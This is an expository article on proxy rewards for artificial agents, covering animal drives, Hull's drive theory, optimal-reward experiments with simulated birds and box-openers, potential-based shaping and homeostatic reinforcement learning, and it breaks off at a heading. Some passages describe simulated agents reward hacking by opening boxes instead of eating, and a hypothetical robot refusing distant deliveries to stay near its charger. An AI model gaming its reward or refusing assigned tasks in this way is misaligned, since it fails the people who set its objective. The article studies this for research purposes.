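# Pain, hunger, fear and curiosity as proxy rewards for artificial agents

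## Reward signals, long-term goals and the drives animals are born with

A proxy reward is an immediate signal that guides an animal's or machine's learning when the ultimate goal is too distant to learn from. Pain, hunger, fear and curiosity are natural examples. They lead an animal to avoid injury, eat, keep away from predators and explore unfamiliar places. On average, these habits leave it with more descendants, although it has no notion of that goal. Engineers have built comparable signals into robots and programs, such as a penalty for a low battery or a bonus for encountering something the program failed to predict.

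Agents need proxy rewards because their real goals so seldom provide feedback. A rat makes many choices in a day. If its only measure of success were leaving descendants, it would get a result weeks or months later, when a litter survived or didn't, and it couldn't tell which choices had mattered. A rat that died before breeding would get its result too late to learn anything. A household robot that is supposed to stay useful for ten years has much the same problem. If it makes one decision a second, it will make about 300 million before it finds out whether it succeeded. Natural selection can work with such sparse feedback because it operates on whole lives over many generations, but an individual learner has only one life and needs feedback early enough to use it.

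### Learning from a reward signal

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. An agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward signal. It learns by changing its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, so that it gets more reward over time. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1911 "law of effect", under which an action that leads to a satisfactory result becomes more likely in the same situation.

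"More reward over time" needs a definition. The usual one is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps later for about 0.004%. For the ten-year robot's final reward to keep at least half its weight, a designer would have to set γ to roughly 0.999999998 or higher. This is possible but doesn't help much, because the robot still receives only one informative reward in ten years.

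Most reinforcement learning methods handle delay with a value function, also known as the critic: the agent's learned estimate of the return that will follow from a given situation. (Barto also draws a box labelled "critic" outside the agent, which issues the reward signal. That is a different component.) The agent then judges each step by comparing what it expected with what it now expects:

δ = r + γV(new situation) − V(old situation)

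A positive δ strengthens the action that led to it, and a negative δ weakens it.

Suppose a robot in a corridor gets a reward of 1 only when it reaches its charger, with γ at 0.9. After some visits, it values the square next to the charger at 1 and the square before that at 0.9, while a third square still has a value of 0. When the robot steps from the third square to the second, δ is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81, so the step counts as a success even though the battery has not started charging. Repetition raises the third square's value to 0.81. From then on, a step forward from that square gives a δ of zero, and a step back to a square worth 0.729 gives about −0.15. The values now rise toward the charger, so the robot can use them to choose each step before it reaches the reward.

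As Barto points out, the mathematics of reinforcement learning takes the reward signal as given, whatever its source, and works with any bounded function that assigns numbers to situations. In an animal, the nervous system produces the signal in response to things in the world, such as food. The "agent" of the theory corresponds only to the part of the brain that learns from that signal. For a robot, a designer has to write the reward function.

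### Objective, reward, value and wanting

Four things now need separate names, because ordinary talk about what an animal or a robot "is after" runs them together.

The objective is the standard by which the designer judges the agent over its whole life. For animals, the corresponding standard is reproductive success, or fitness. The reward signal is the number the agent actually receives. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) formally separates the objective from the reward signal. It uses a fitness function to score an entire history of behaviour and a reward function to score moments within it, and the two need not resemble each other. The learned value is the agent's forecast of reward, which can be wrong. The goal the agent ends up with is whatever its plans actually aim at.

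A delivery robot might have the objective of delivering parcels for ten years and a reward signal that includes a penalty for a low battery. It learns from experience to assign a high value to the corridor with the charger. If it then starts refusing distant deliveries to stay near that corridor, staying near the charger has become a goal that nobody wrote into the reward signal.

Conversely, an agent may not pursue something that would give it a strong reward. Steve Byrnes, who researches the motivations of brain-like AI, gives the example of heroin in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Heroin would presumably set off an intense reward signal in him, but he isn't trying to get any. A plausible explanation is that his value estimates come from a life without heroin, and his plans already serve other things that addiction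 would wreck. Byrnes also stresses that a critic has to extrapolate from past rewards to plans unlike anything the agent has tried. When it extrapolates wrongly, what the agent wants doesn't match what would reward it.

### Hull's theory of drives

Psychologists had a theory of built-in reward well before computers could use one. Robert Woodworth introduced the word "drive" in 1918, with the automobile and other new machines in mind. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) quote him as saying, "I got it from mechanics," where a drive is the supply of energy that sets a machine moving. Clark Hull turned the idea into a general theory of behaviour, which dominated the psychology of motivation in the late 1930s and the 1940s, according to the textbook chapter *Competence Motivation*.

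Hull's theory starts from the body's deficits, which he called tissue needs. A lack of food or water produces a primary drive, which energises behaviour. Hull's primary drives included hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. When an action reduces the need, and with it the drive, the reduction acts as a primary reward, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat the action. Hull based the theory on homeostasis, the physiologist Walter Cannon's term for the way a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other internal quantities near a set point.

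Animals also do many things that don't get them food, which Hull explained by secondary reinforcement. If a light regularly comes on before food, the light becomes rewarding, and an animal will work to switch it on. Singh and colleagues match primary reward to a reinforcement learner's hardwired reward signal and secondary reward to its value function. The robot that "succeeded" by moving one square closer to its charger was responding to a secondary reward.

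The theory is simple and easy to program. Barto notes that designers of artificial agents still use it when they monitor fuel level or temperature and convert any reduction in a deficit into reward. As an account of animals, though, it is a strong claim, because it requires every reward either to reduce a bodily need or to have become rewarding through association with something that does.

### Rats on electrified grids and monkeys at windows

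Eating was hard to explain purely as a way to correct a deficit. Animals that aren't hungry still prefer some foods to others, and they eagerly eat things that do nothing for any deficit. Exploration was even harder to explain this way.

In 1925 John Dashiell recorded that even a hungry rat, returned to a rearranged nest box, finishes exploring before it eats. Five years later Henry Nissen tried to measure this tendency in a study reprinted in Warden's *Animal Motivation* (1931). He put each of twenty male rats in a box whose only exit led across an electrified floor to a maze of small corridors containing wood shavings, wooden blocks, corks and a rubber mat. After a few practice crossings, he tested each rat for twenty minutes, letting it explore for about eight to ten seconds after each crossing before lifting it back to the start.

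The twenty rats made 120 crossings, an average of six each. Ten rats that crossed towards food, though they had just come from a well-stocked cage, averaged 2.7, and ten that crossed towards water without being thirsty averaged 3.7. So the corridors drew rats over the grid, but the effect was modest. Nissen called the result not entirely reliable statistically, and Warden, who compared the drives across the research programme, described the exploration scores as extremely low. Neither Dashiell nor Nissen showed that a hungry rat would cross an electrified grid to explore, because Dashiell's hungry rats faced no shock and Nissen's rats had eaten.

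The encyclopedia entry *Stimulation Drives* describes rhesus monkeys that held a spring-loaded door open for several hours a day, day after day, to see a busy scene outside. The sight of other monkeys always interested them. They also learned to tell yellow from blue when the only reward was a look at their surroundings. Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance* illustrates work by Robert Butler and Harry Harlow in which a toy train on the other side of the door was a stronger incentive than a bowl of fruit. Harlow's monkeys also spent hours learning to undo a mechanical puzzle that had nothing inside it.

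None of this refutes Hull by itself. The rat studies predate his main 1943 book, and his theory could explain them if exploring had so often led to food or safety that novelty had become a secondary reward. Nissen had suggested this possibility in 1930. Two other observations count against it. Infant monkeys start handling objects within days of birth, which leaves little time for novelty to become associated with anything. And a secondary reward normally fades unless the primary one keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore remains rewarding without that. Singh and colleagues conclude that the weight of evidence favours a built-in motive. That seems right, and the second observation is probably the stronger evidence, since it doesn't depend on guesses about what a newborn monkey has had time to learn.

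It is less clear what this motive drives animals to seek. *Stimulation Drives* questions whether animals seek knowledge as such and proposes instead a drive for stimulation and for changes in it. Monkeys kept in the dark for up to eight hours press a lever for a flash of light more often the longer they have been there, which looks much like hunger. About twenty studies of whether food or water deprivation makes rats explore more have given inconsistent results, partly because many did not separate exploring from running about.

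Several psychologists tried to repair Hull's theory by adding a curiosity drive to his list. Robert White objected in 1959 that such additions would stretch the concept of a drive beyond recognition. Exploration does not arise from a tissue need, and it tails off gradually, whereas eating ends in a clear act of satisfaction. A bigger problem for the theory is that an exploring animal often seeks more excitement, so a rise in the supposed drive is rewarding. Hull held that a fall in a drive is rewarding, so if a fall in the drive to explore amounts to boredom, boredom should be the reward for exploring. White proposed a separate motive, effectance, to deal competently with one's surroundings.

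White's criticism refutes the idea that all reward is relief, but not the broader idea that some rewards are built in. For artificial agents, the word "drive" is useful in this broader sense, meaning a source of reward or penalty that is present before any learning, whether or not it comes from a deficit. Curiosity is a drive under this definition.

### Drives, reflexes and learned goals

A reflex is a fixed response to a stimulus. A hand jerks back from a hot stove in the same way whether or not the person is hungry or in a hurry. A drive makes some outcomes better or worse for the animal but leaves open how it acts. The pain of a burn, for example, is a penalty that favors any behavior that prevents another burn, such as using a thicker cloth or a longer spoon, or eating a cold lunch. Getting an oven glove is a learned goal, because a person reaches for the glove only after learning that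 it prevents burns.

The same distinction applies to robots. A designer can program a machine to reverse whenever its bumper touches something, or can penalise hard contact and let the machine learn to avoid it. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) argues that the penalty is both easier to engineer and more robust, because unexpected conditions can defeat a scripted behaviour, while an agent with an objective can adapt. However, the machine's behaviour is harder to predict with a penalty than with a reversing routine, because it may learn any behaviour that avoids hard contact.

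Barto describes an experiment in which a drive changed behaviour that animals had already learned. Hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When some of them were tested after a full meal, they immediately ran more slowly, without first having to learn that the food had become less rewarding. If a fixed link between seeing the alley and running had controlled their behaviour, they would have run at the old speed. Instead, the rats' internal state determined how much they valued the food. To get the same effect in a robot, a designer has to include the battery level in the value function's input, along with the camera data.

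### From animal signals to sensors

To turn a drive into a reward signal, a designer needs something to measure. LeCun's candidates for a robot are external force overload, dangerous electrical, chemical or thermal surroundings, excessive power consumption and low energy reserves. He treats these as costs to minimise, which are rewards with the sign reversed. For software agents, Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, list many measurable quantities that could serve as rewards, including cost, error rates and energy consumption.

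| Drive | Animal signal | Robot sensor | Software counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Low blood sugar | Low energy reserve, excessive power use | Energy consumption, cost* |
| Pain | Harmful contact, such as an electric shock | Force overload* | Error rate* |
| Fear | A sign of danger, such as a dog's bark | Dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity | Forecast of a rise in errors or cost* |
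| Curiosity | Novelty, surprise, complexity | Camera images that the robot failed to predict* | Error in predicting new data* |

*Illustration: the match between signal and drive comes from neither LeCun nor Silver and Sutton.*

The hunger row is the most literal, since a battery runs down much as the body's energy store does. Pain has a less exact equivalent in software. Returning a wrong answer does not damage a program, and an error rate resembles pain only in that it immediately signals that something has gone wrong.

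Fear has two sources in LeCun's scheme. Some dangers, such as extreme heat, are easy enough to recognise that a designer can hardwire the penalty. Other fear comes from the critic, which learns to anticipate harm.

Curiosity has no sensor of its own. LeCun includes it among the drives but doesn't specify what to measure, so the asterisked entries use prediction error, which the agent computes by comparing what it expected with what it observed. This signal changes as the agent learns. A corridor is no longer new once the robot has learned it, whereas a low battery reading doesn't depend on what the robot knows.

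Silver and Sutton's quantities also differ from animal drives in that many of them describe a user or the wider world, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton would let the user's requests change which quantities are used. Energy consumption would be a drive like hunger only if a designer fixed it as a reward before the agent started to learn.

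## Why an agent can do better when it is rewarded for something other than its goal

An agent's objective can be a poor reward even when the designer can measure it and the agent has plenty of time to learn from it, so delay is not the only reason to add other rewards. Rewarding the objective directly would mean, for example, giving a litter-collecting robot one point for each piece it collects. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, where the objective was eating, agents rewarded only for eating ate far less than agents rewarded mostly for something else.

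### Choosing a reward function by its results

The simulations test what Singh and colleagues call the optimal reward framework. It treats the reward function as one more part of the agent for the designer to choose, like the size of its memory. The best reward function is the one whose agent scores highest on the objective:

r* = arg max over r in R_A of 𝔼[F(h)], with E drawn from P and h drawn from ⟨A(r), E⟩

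- A is the agent apart from its reward: its senses, memory and learning algorithm.
- R_A is the set of reward functions under consideration for that agent, and r is one of them.
- P is a probability distribution over environments, and E is one environment drawn from it.
- ⟨A(r), E⟩ is the range of lives, with their probabilities, that the agent might lead in E when r is its reward. The history h is one such life, from first step to last.
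- F is the fitness function, which scores h.
- 𝔼 is the average over environments and over chance events within a life, and "arg max" picks the r that makes this average largest.

To apply the formula, a designer gives the agent a candidate reward function, runs the agent for a full life in many environments, and averages the fitness scores. The designer repeats this for every candidate and keeps the one with the highest average.

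There are two searches, one inside the other. During its life, the agent searches for a policy that brings in a lot of r, and F plays no part in its learning. Evolution or a designer carries out the outer search, which compares reward functions by F alone. Singh and colleagues expected the outer search to capture what environments have in common, leaving the agent to learn what varies between them. For example, if food always comes in boxes, the reward function can favour opening boxes in every environment, but each agent has to learn where the boxes are because their locations differ.

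R_A always includes the fitness-based reward, which gives the agent its fitness as it earns it. By definition, then, the best reward function in R_A does at least as well as the fitness-based reward, on average, in the environments that P covers. Only experiments can show whether another reward ever does better, and by how much.

### A bird that stops finding worms

In one experiment, a simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a 3×3 grid. Walls separate the rows into three corridors, each with a dead end on the right, so the bird can only change corridors on the left side. A worm lies at one of the three dead ends. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm unless they are on the same square. Its fitness is the number of worms it eats.

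The bird records how often each action in each situation led to each next situation, treats these frequencies as probabilities, and plans the best route at every step. The one flaw in its model is the assumption that only the current observation matters. A dead end that the bird has just found empty will stay empty until the bird eats somewhere else, but the bird cannot remember having checked it.

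Singh and colleagues gave it rewards of the form

r = β_F φ_F + β_c φ_c, where φ_c = 1 − 1/c

Here φ_F is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. φ_c is 0 if the bird repeats an action immediately and 0.9 if it repeats it after ten steps. The weights β_F and β_c set how much eating and novelty count.

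| Reward | Weight on eating (β_F) | Weight on actions not tried recently (β_c) | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best mixture found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

*Averages over 200 environments, each with its own random sequence of worm positions.*

The bird rewarded only for eating did much worse than one that moved at random. Until its first meal, it has no reason to prefer any action, so it wanders. Suppose it then finds a worm at the end of the top corridor. Its model now contains one route to a reward, so it plans to take that route again. The next worm is never in the same place. Each wasted trip lowers the estimated chance of finding food there, but the estimate never reaches zero, and the model predicts no food anywhere else. The bird therefore keeps returning to the top corridor, even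 though a worm can reappear there only after the bird has eaten elsewhere.

An average of 1.09 worms fits this account because it means most birds ate once and never again. A longer life barely helps, since the same kind of bird averaged fewer than two worms when Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) ran it for 200,000 steps in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*.

The bird's model is just as wrong with the best mixture, but the bonus for neglected actions outweighs the food it wrongly expects in the top corridor. The bird visits the corridors in turn and eats what it finds. It still needs the small weight on eating, because otherwise it would mostly walk past the worms.

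Singh and colleagues designed this world themselves, and they chose the novelty term because they expected it to help. Their result shows that an agent rewarded for a proxy can do several hundred times better than one rewarded for the objective itself, but not how often this happens in worlds that weren't built to demonstrate it.

### Too much reward for opening boxes

A second experiment used a different kind of learner and a reward for handling objects. The agent lives on a 6×6 grid with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box holds food, but the food escapes one step after the agent opens the box, so the agent has to eat immediately. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. In the harder version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000, so nothing it does in that first half can raise its fitness.

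Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which gave a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and box positions. In the harder version, the best one gave the agent 0.5 when it had just eaten and both boxes were open, and 0.3 when it had just eaten and one was open. A hungry agent received −0.05 at most steps but only −0.01 while a box was opening, even if the box was empty.

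That was enough to make the agents play with the boxes during the half of their lives without food. When food arrived, they already knew how to get it and ate at a nearly steady rate from the start. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then. They also settled on a worse routine, waiting beside one box until it closed. The other agents ran back and forth between the two boxes, which is faster because a box takes ten steps to close on average and the walk usually takes fewer.

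Some of the 54,000 reward functions made agents keep both boxes open more often than the best one did. Those agents ate less because they did not take the time to eat after opening a box. This is a small-scale example of reward hacking, since rewarding agents for opening boxes serves the objective when that reward is weighted correctly against the reward for eating, but makes them open boxes instead of eating when it is too large.

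The right weight can fall within a narrow range. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put food in one corner of a similar grid and water in another. Only eating counted towards fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best eating-only reward penalised thirst. The best results came when a hungry agent's reward was 0.04 lower if it was also thirsty, on a scale from −1 to 1. Performance dropped quickly when this penalty was larger or smaller, and some reward functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agents ate too rarely.

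### Making up for what the agent can't do

Sorg and colleagues attribute these gains to the agents' limitations. The bird needed a bonus for novelty because it had no memory, and the box-opener needed a bonus for play because its life was too short to learn everything after the food arrived. On this view, a well-chosen proxy reward compensates for an agent's limitations, and an agent without limitations would not need one.

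This time the bird could see the worm, and they tested the idea by directly varying how far ahead it could plan, from zero to nine steps. For each planning depth they searched for the best mixture of rewards for eating and novelty. At depth zero the bird acted at random whatever its reward. At intermediate depths the mixture helped, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning would have. From depth eight, the number of steps in the longest trip to a meal in this grid, the bird rewarded only for eating behaved optimally, so no other reward could improve on it.

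In the version with hidden worms, Sorg and colleagues also built a bird that remembered which dead ends it had checked since its last meal. It ate 0.115 worms per step. The forgetful bird ate 0.075 with the best reward mixture, and a bird moving at random ate 0.006. The proxy reward let the forgetful bird eat about two thirds as much as the bird with the better memory.

A reward that differs from the objective can help only an agent with limited abilities. An agent with unlimited abilities, rewarded for the objective, already finds the policy that scores highest on it. Because real agents are limited, Sorg and colleagues conclude that designers should often give them goals that differ from the designers' own.

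### Why people enjoy eating

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) had reached much the same conclusion about human tastes. In *Information, evolution and utility*, they argue that a person who misjudges causes and probabilities does better with a direct liking for things such as food and sex than by valuing descendants alone. Valuing only descendants would be best for someone who fully understood those causes and probabilities.

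Their model has a single decision. Someone can accept or reject an option, such as food that is risky to fetch. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. Its probability is p after accepting and q after rejecting. The person sees only imperfect signs of p and q, and forms an estimate δ of the difference p − q. Success is worth 1 to them, and the act of accepting brings an extra satisfaction y, so they accept whenever y + δ is above zero. Natural selection favours the y for which

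𝔼[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

People should feel undecided exactly when the two choices really are equally good on average. If their estimates are right, y is zero and they need no preference for the act itself.

In one of the paper's examples, p is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the person perceives it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but their impression of it is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without any extra satisfaction, they are undecided when p equals the noise. In those cases p averages 1/2, which is more than 1/3, so they ought to accept. The best value of y, the extra satisfaction, is 1/3. With that y, p ranges from 0 to 2/3 in the undecided cases and averages 1/3, the same as q.

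The strength of a taste therefore measures how far people misjudge a thing's usefulness when the decision is close, not how useful the thing is. People need no separate reward for an activity whose benefits they judge correctly. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people need no built-in liking for courtship if they like sex and know what leads to it.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution can adjust tastes more easily than it can correct beliefs. A mutation can easily make someone like carrots a little more, whereas building in an understanding of vitamin A would require a vastly harder search. This is plausible, but the paper offers a mathematical model and no measurements of people. The model explains why an imperfect reasoner would evolve tastes for intermediate things, without establishing that any particular taste arose this way.

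### When the agent or its world changes

Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) note in *Strong Mitigation* that the best reward function depends jointly on the agent, the distribution of environments and the objective. If one of them changes, an earlier search for the best reward function no longer gives any reason to trust the one it found.

Improving an agent can make its proxy reward a bad one. Suppose a designer upgrades the forgetful bird so that it can see worms from anywhere and plan the whole trip, but doesn't change its reward. The bird still gets 0.147 for eating a worm and about 0.89, roughly six times as much, for taking an action it last took ten steps ago. It would presumably keep touring the corridors when it could walk straight to its food. The best reward would now be for eating alone, although that reward was disastrous for the old bird.

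A changed environment can have the same effect. Samuelson and Swinkels mention the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter, which they think people should resist now that the odds of starvation are different. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider an artificial agent that meets new terrain after its designer has checked its reward function against a few familiar training scenarios. They propose that the agent should treat the reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, interpret it in light of the scenarios the designer had in mind, and plan cautiously where the true objective remains uncertain.

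In another experiment by Sorg and colleagues, a proxy reward tuned for one world also worked well in another. Each world had a spot where the agent's model made bad predictions. One had a dark room in which the agent couldn't tell two squares apart, and the other had a giant fan that blew it away from the worm. The reward combined eating with a penalty for entering places where the model had recently been wrong and a fading bonus for rarely tried actions. With weights tuned for the dark room, the agent ate 0.078 worms per step in the windy world. It ate 0.081 with weights tuned for the windy world itself, and 0.034 when it was rewarded only for eating.

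The transfer worked because the agent kept the same weakness and both worlds had a route around the trouble spot. If the only food had been behind the fan, the same penalty would probably have kept the agent from eating. Transfer depends on the agent still having the limitation that the reward compensates for, and on the same compensation still leading to the objective.

### Potential-based shaping

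Adding rewards can teach an agent the wrong thing, although there is a way of adding them that avoids this risk. For example, the robot in the corridor gets a reward of 1 for reaching its charger, with γ at 0.9. Suppose that reaching the charger ends the run, and that the designer, to speed up learning, adds 0.5 for every step towards it and nothing for steps away. From the neighbouring square, going to the charger is now worth 1.5, but stepping back and forth for ever is worth about 2.4, so the best policy is never to charge.

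Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to the form of the added reward. In the form they recommend, the designer assigns each situation a number Φ, called its potential, and adds

γΦ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

to the reward at each step. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs. The bonus for arriving somewhere disappears against the deduction for leaving it, and only −Φ(starting situation) remains. (This assumes that the potential is zero where the run ends, or that discounting makes the last term vanish.) Every policy that starts from the same place gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

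If the potential is 1 beside the charger and 0.9 one square further away, a step back adds 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 to the reward and the step forward again adds 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, so pacing back and forth now loses reward. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other kind of addition may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

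This guarantee also means that shaping does not help the forgetful bird. The theorem holds for any rules about how actions lead to new situations, including the mistaken rules in the bird's model. Whatever potential a designer assigns to the situations the bird can distinguish, the best plan under that model is still to return to the empty corridor. The novelty bonus helps the bird because it changes which plan is best under that model.

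The effect of shaping also fades in agents that learn values by trial and error. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such an agent learns exactly as it would without the bonus if the potentials were added to its initial value estimates. Experience gradually overwrites those initial values. A shaping bonus for handling boxes would therefore help only if its effect outlasted the 10,000 steps without food.

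Shaping can help an agent whose only limitation is how far ahead it plans. If a planner looks d steps ahead, the bonuses along a route add up to γ^d Φ(final situation) − Φ(starting situation), so a well-chosen potential Φ can draw it towards a worm beyond its planning range. But shaping does not help an agent that plans without limit using a false model.

### Whether exploration belongs in the reward

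A critic might say that the forgetful bird had a bad algorithm, and that its designers should have fixed that instead of changing the reward. Reinforcement learning programs usually have a separate mechanism for exploring, such as occasionally taking a random action. The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, advises designers to use the reward to communicate what they want, not how to achieve it. A bonus for untried actions seems to go against this advice, because it rewards a way of reaching the goal.

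This disagreement is partly about labels, since a programmer could put the same novelty bonus inside the planner, call it an exploration rule, and get the same behaviour. The bonus helps because the planner can look ahead to it. A bird that explored by acting at random ate 60 worms, while the bird with the novelty bonus could plan a whole tour of neglected corridors and ate over 400. That bird also had to keep exploring all its life because each meal moved the food, whereas most programs are designed to stop exploring as soon as possible.

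The critic is right when a better algorithm is available. The bird that remembered which dead ends it had checked did better than the forgetful bird did with any mixture of rewards. A designer who can give an agent that memory should probably do so and reward it for eating. The case for the proxy reward is strongest when the designer can't remove the agent's limitation or doesn't know exactly what it is.

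Barto is also a co-author of the bird and box experiments, and he and his colleagues still endorse the textbook's advice for rewards that a person writes by intuition. Their good reward functions came from an extensive search. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that the caution is justified. The researchers watched experts design rewards and found signs of overfitting, meaning that a reward suits little beyond the conditions in which its designer tuned it. The experts also tended to judge each action in each situation separately, although the algorithm maximises the total reward. A small reward for opening a box looks reasonable when considered alone, but it causes trouble when an agent can collect it hundreds of times without eating.

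### Automating the search for a reward function

Trying every candidate reward function, as the first experiments did, is practical only for tiny problems. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) replaced the exhaustive search in the food-and-water task with genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines small programs, keeping those that perform best. The evolved reward functions beat the best of the 3,240 original candidates, partly because they weren't restricted to a fixed grid of values. Adding as many as four irrelevant inputs slowed the search only slightly.

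Another approach is to adjust the reward function gradually in whatever direction improves the results. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, did this during the agent's life, so that the designer didn't have to run thousands of complete lives first. Their method was for agents that plan. Zheng, Oh and Singh, in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, later extended it to agents that learn their policies directly, including some that play Atari games. Their program alternates between updating the policy and updating a learned bonus, which is added to the game score to make the agent's reward. It first changes the policy to earn more of this combined reward. Then it calculates how a slightly different bonus would have altered that change, and adjusts the bonus in the direction that would have led to a higher score. The program uses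 only the game score to evaluate the bonus, just as the original formula uses only F to evaluate r. The agents improved in most, but not all, of the games and simulated robot tasks.

Searching for a better reward function takes computing time that the agent could use for planning. Bratman and colleagues compared the two uses in a small foraging world and in the board game Othello. In the foraging world, an agent with less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision did better when it used part of that time to improve its reward function. With more time, it did better by planning further ahead for the objective itself. In Othello, the learned reward depended on which squares each side held. Searching for it nearly doubled the time per move for one of the larger planners, but given the same total time, the agents that searched still played better than those that only planned.

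More recently, researchers have used language models to propose candidate reward functions. Eureka, for example, has a language model write them as code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites two other systems: RF-Agent, in which a language-model agent explores a tree of possible reward functions, and REvolve, which evolves them using human feedback. Language models can draw on a written description of the task, so a person doesn't have to list the relevant features and weights beforehand. The outer search still needs a measure of success. If people supply it, the result depends on how well their judgements reflect what they want.

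*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes checking a candidate reward function by measuring how closely its ranking of different courses of behaviour matches that of a person with a stake in the outcome. The paper warns that this measure could mislead designers if people's stated preferences don't reflect their real views. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) takes up the same problem and moves from tuning rewards by hand to learning them.

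None of these methods can find a good reward function if the set of candidates doesn't contain one. The essay *reward function design a starter pack* makes this point about rewards for future general-purpose AI. It describes a space with a hundred adjustable parameters and no good settings as "a 100-dimensional snake pit", which no method of choosing could make safe. In the formula, this is a problem with R_A. The search returns the best member of the set, and the bird's set contained a good one because the bird's designers had thought to include novelty.

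## Hunger as a reward for keeping internal levels in range

The simplest way to give a robot hunger is to reward it for charging its battery. But the robot could then collect unlimited reward by repeatedly draining and recharging the battery. A designer can prevent this by making the penalty for losing charge equal to the reward for regaining it, so that a full cycle yields no net reward.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014) generalized this rule in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They combined Hull's idea that relieving a bodily need is rewarding with modern reinforcement learning, and proposed the result as a theory of how animals learn to eat, drink and keep warm. Other researchers have since used the same kind of reward in simulated agents.

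### Reward as a fall in the drive

The theory starts with a measure of how far the body is from its ideal condition. Each internal level h, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a set point h*. The drive D combines the deviations of all the levels into one number:

D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for a step is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

r = D(before) − D(after)

"Drive" here means a quantity that rises and falls, though elsewhere it means a built-in source of reward. The exponents n and m determine how quickly the drive grows as a level moves away from its set point and how different needs affect each other.

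Suppose an agent has only one level, with a set point of 100, and that n is 6 and m is 3. The drive is then the square of the deviation. A meal that raises the level by 20 earns these rewards:

| Level before the meal | Drive before | Level after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 80 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| 90 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 120 | 400 | −400 |

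The same meal gives three times as much reward at level 60 as at level 80, and it gives a negative reward to an agent that is already full. If n and m were equal, the drive would be the distance from the set point, and the meal would give a reward of 20 at both level 60 and level 80.

The squared drive also makes the agent cautious. At level 60, a guaranteed meal of 20 gives a reward of 1,200, while a coin toss between a meal of 40 and no meal gives 800 on average. Keramati and Gutkin recommend exponents with n > m > 1 because such exponents reproduce patterns like these, which researchers have seen in animals. For example, rats work harder for food the hungrier they are. Because Keramati and Gutkin chose the exponents with such patterns in mind, the match is only weak evidence for the theory.

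### Why collecting this reward keeps levels steady

Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. The return is then

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁, for example, is subtracted in the first bracket and comes back in the second, multiplied by γ. What remains of it is −(1 − γ)D₁. If the same is done for the other terms, the return becomes

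D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so it can increase the return only by reducing the sum in the second bracket. That sum adds up all later drives, giving earlier ones more weight. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the policy that collects the most discounted reward also keeps discounted deviations smallest.

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the second part is zero, so the total reward is the first drive minus the last, whatever happens in between. For example, two agents both start at level 60. One eats two meals straight away and stays at 100. The other lets its level fall to 40 and then eats three meals. Both earn 1,600 in total. With γ at 0.9, the first earns 1,560 and the second about 1,064, because the second spent longer away from its set point.

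Keramati and Gutkin take this as a reason why animals discount the future, since without discounting an animal would have no reason to avoid a dangerous deviation that it could reverse later. This conclusion depends on defining reward as a change in the drive. If each agent instead received a penalty equal to its drive at every step, the first agent's penalties would total 400 and the second's 5,600, even without discounting. A designer who wants a stable level can therefore use this penalty instead of relying on γ.

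The proof also connects reward only to stability, which is itself a proxy. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that survival matters in evolution as a means of reproducing, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves. The gap is more obvious for a delivery robot, which could keep its internal levels almost perfectly stable by never leaving its charger but would then deliver no parcels.

### Weighing hunger against a task

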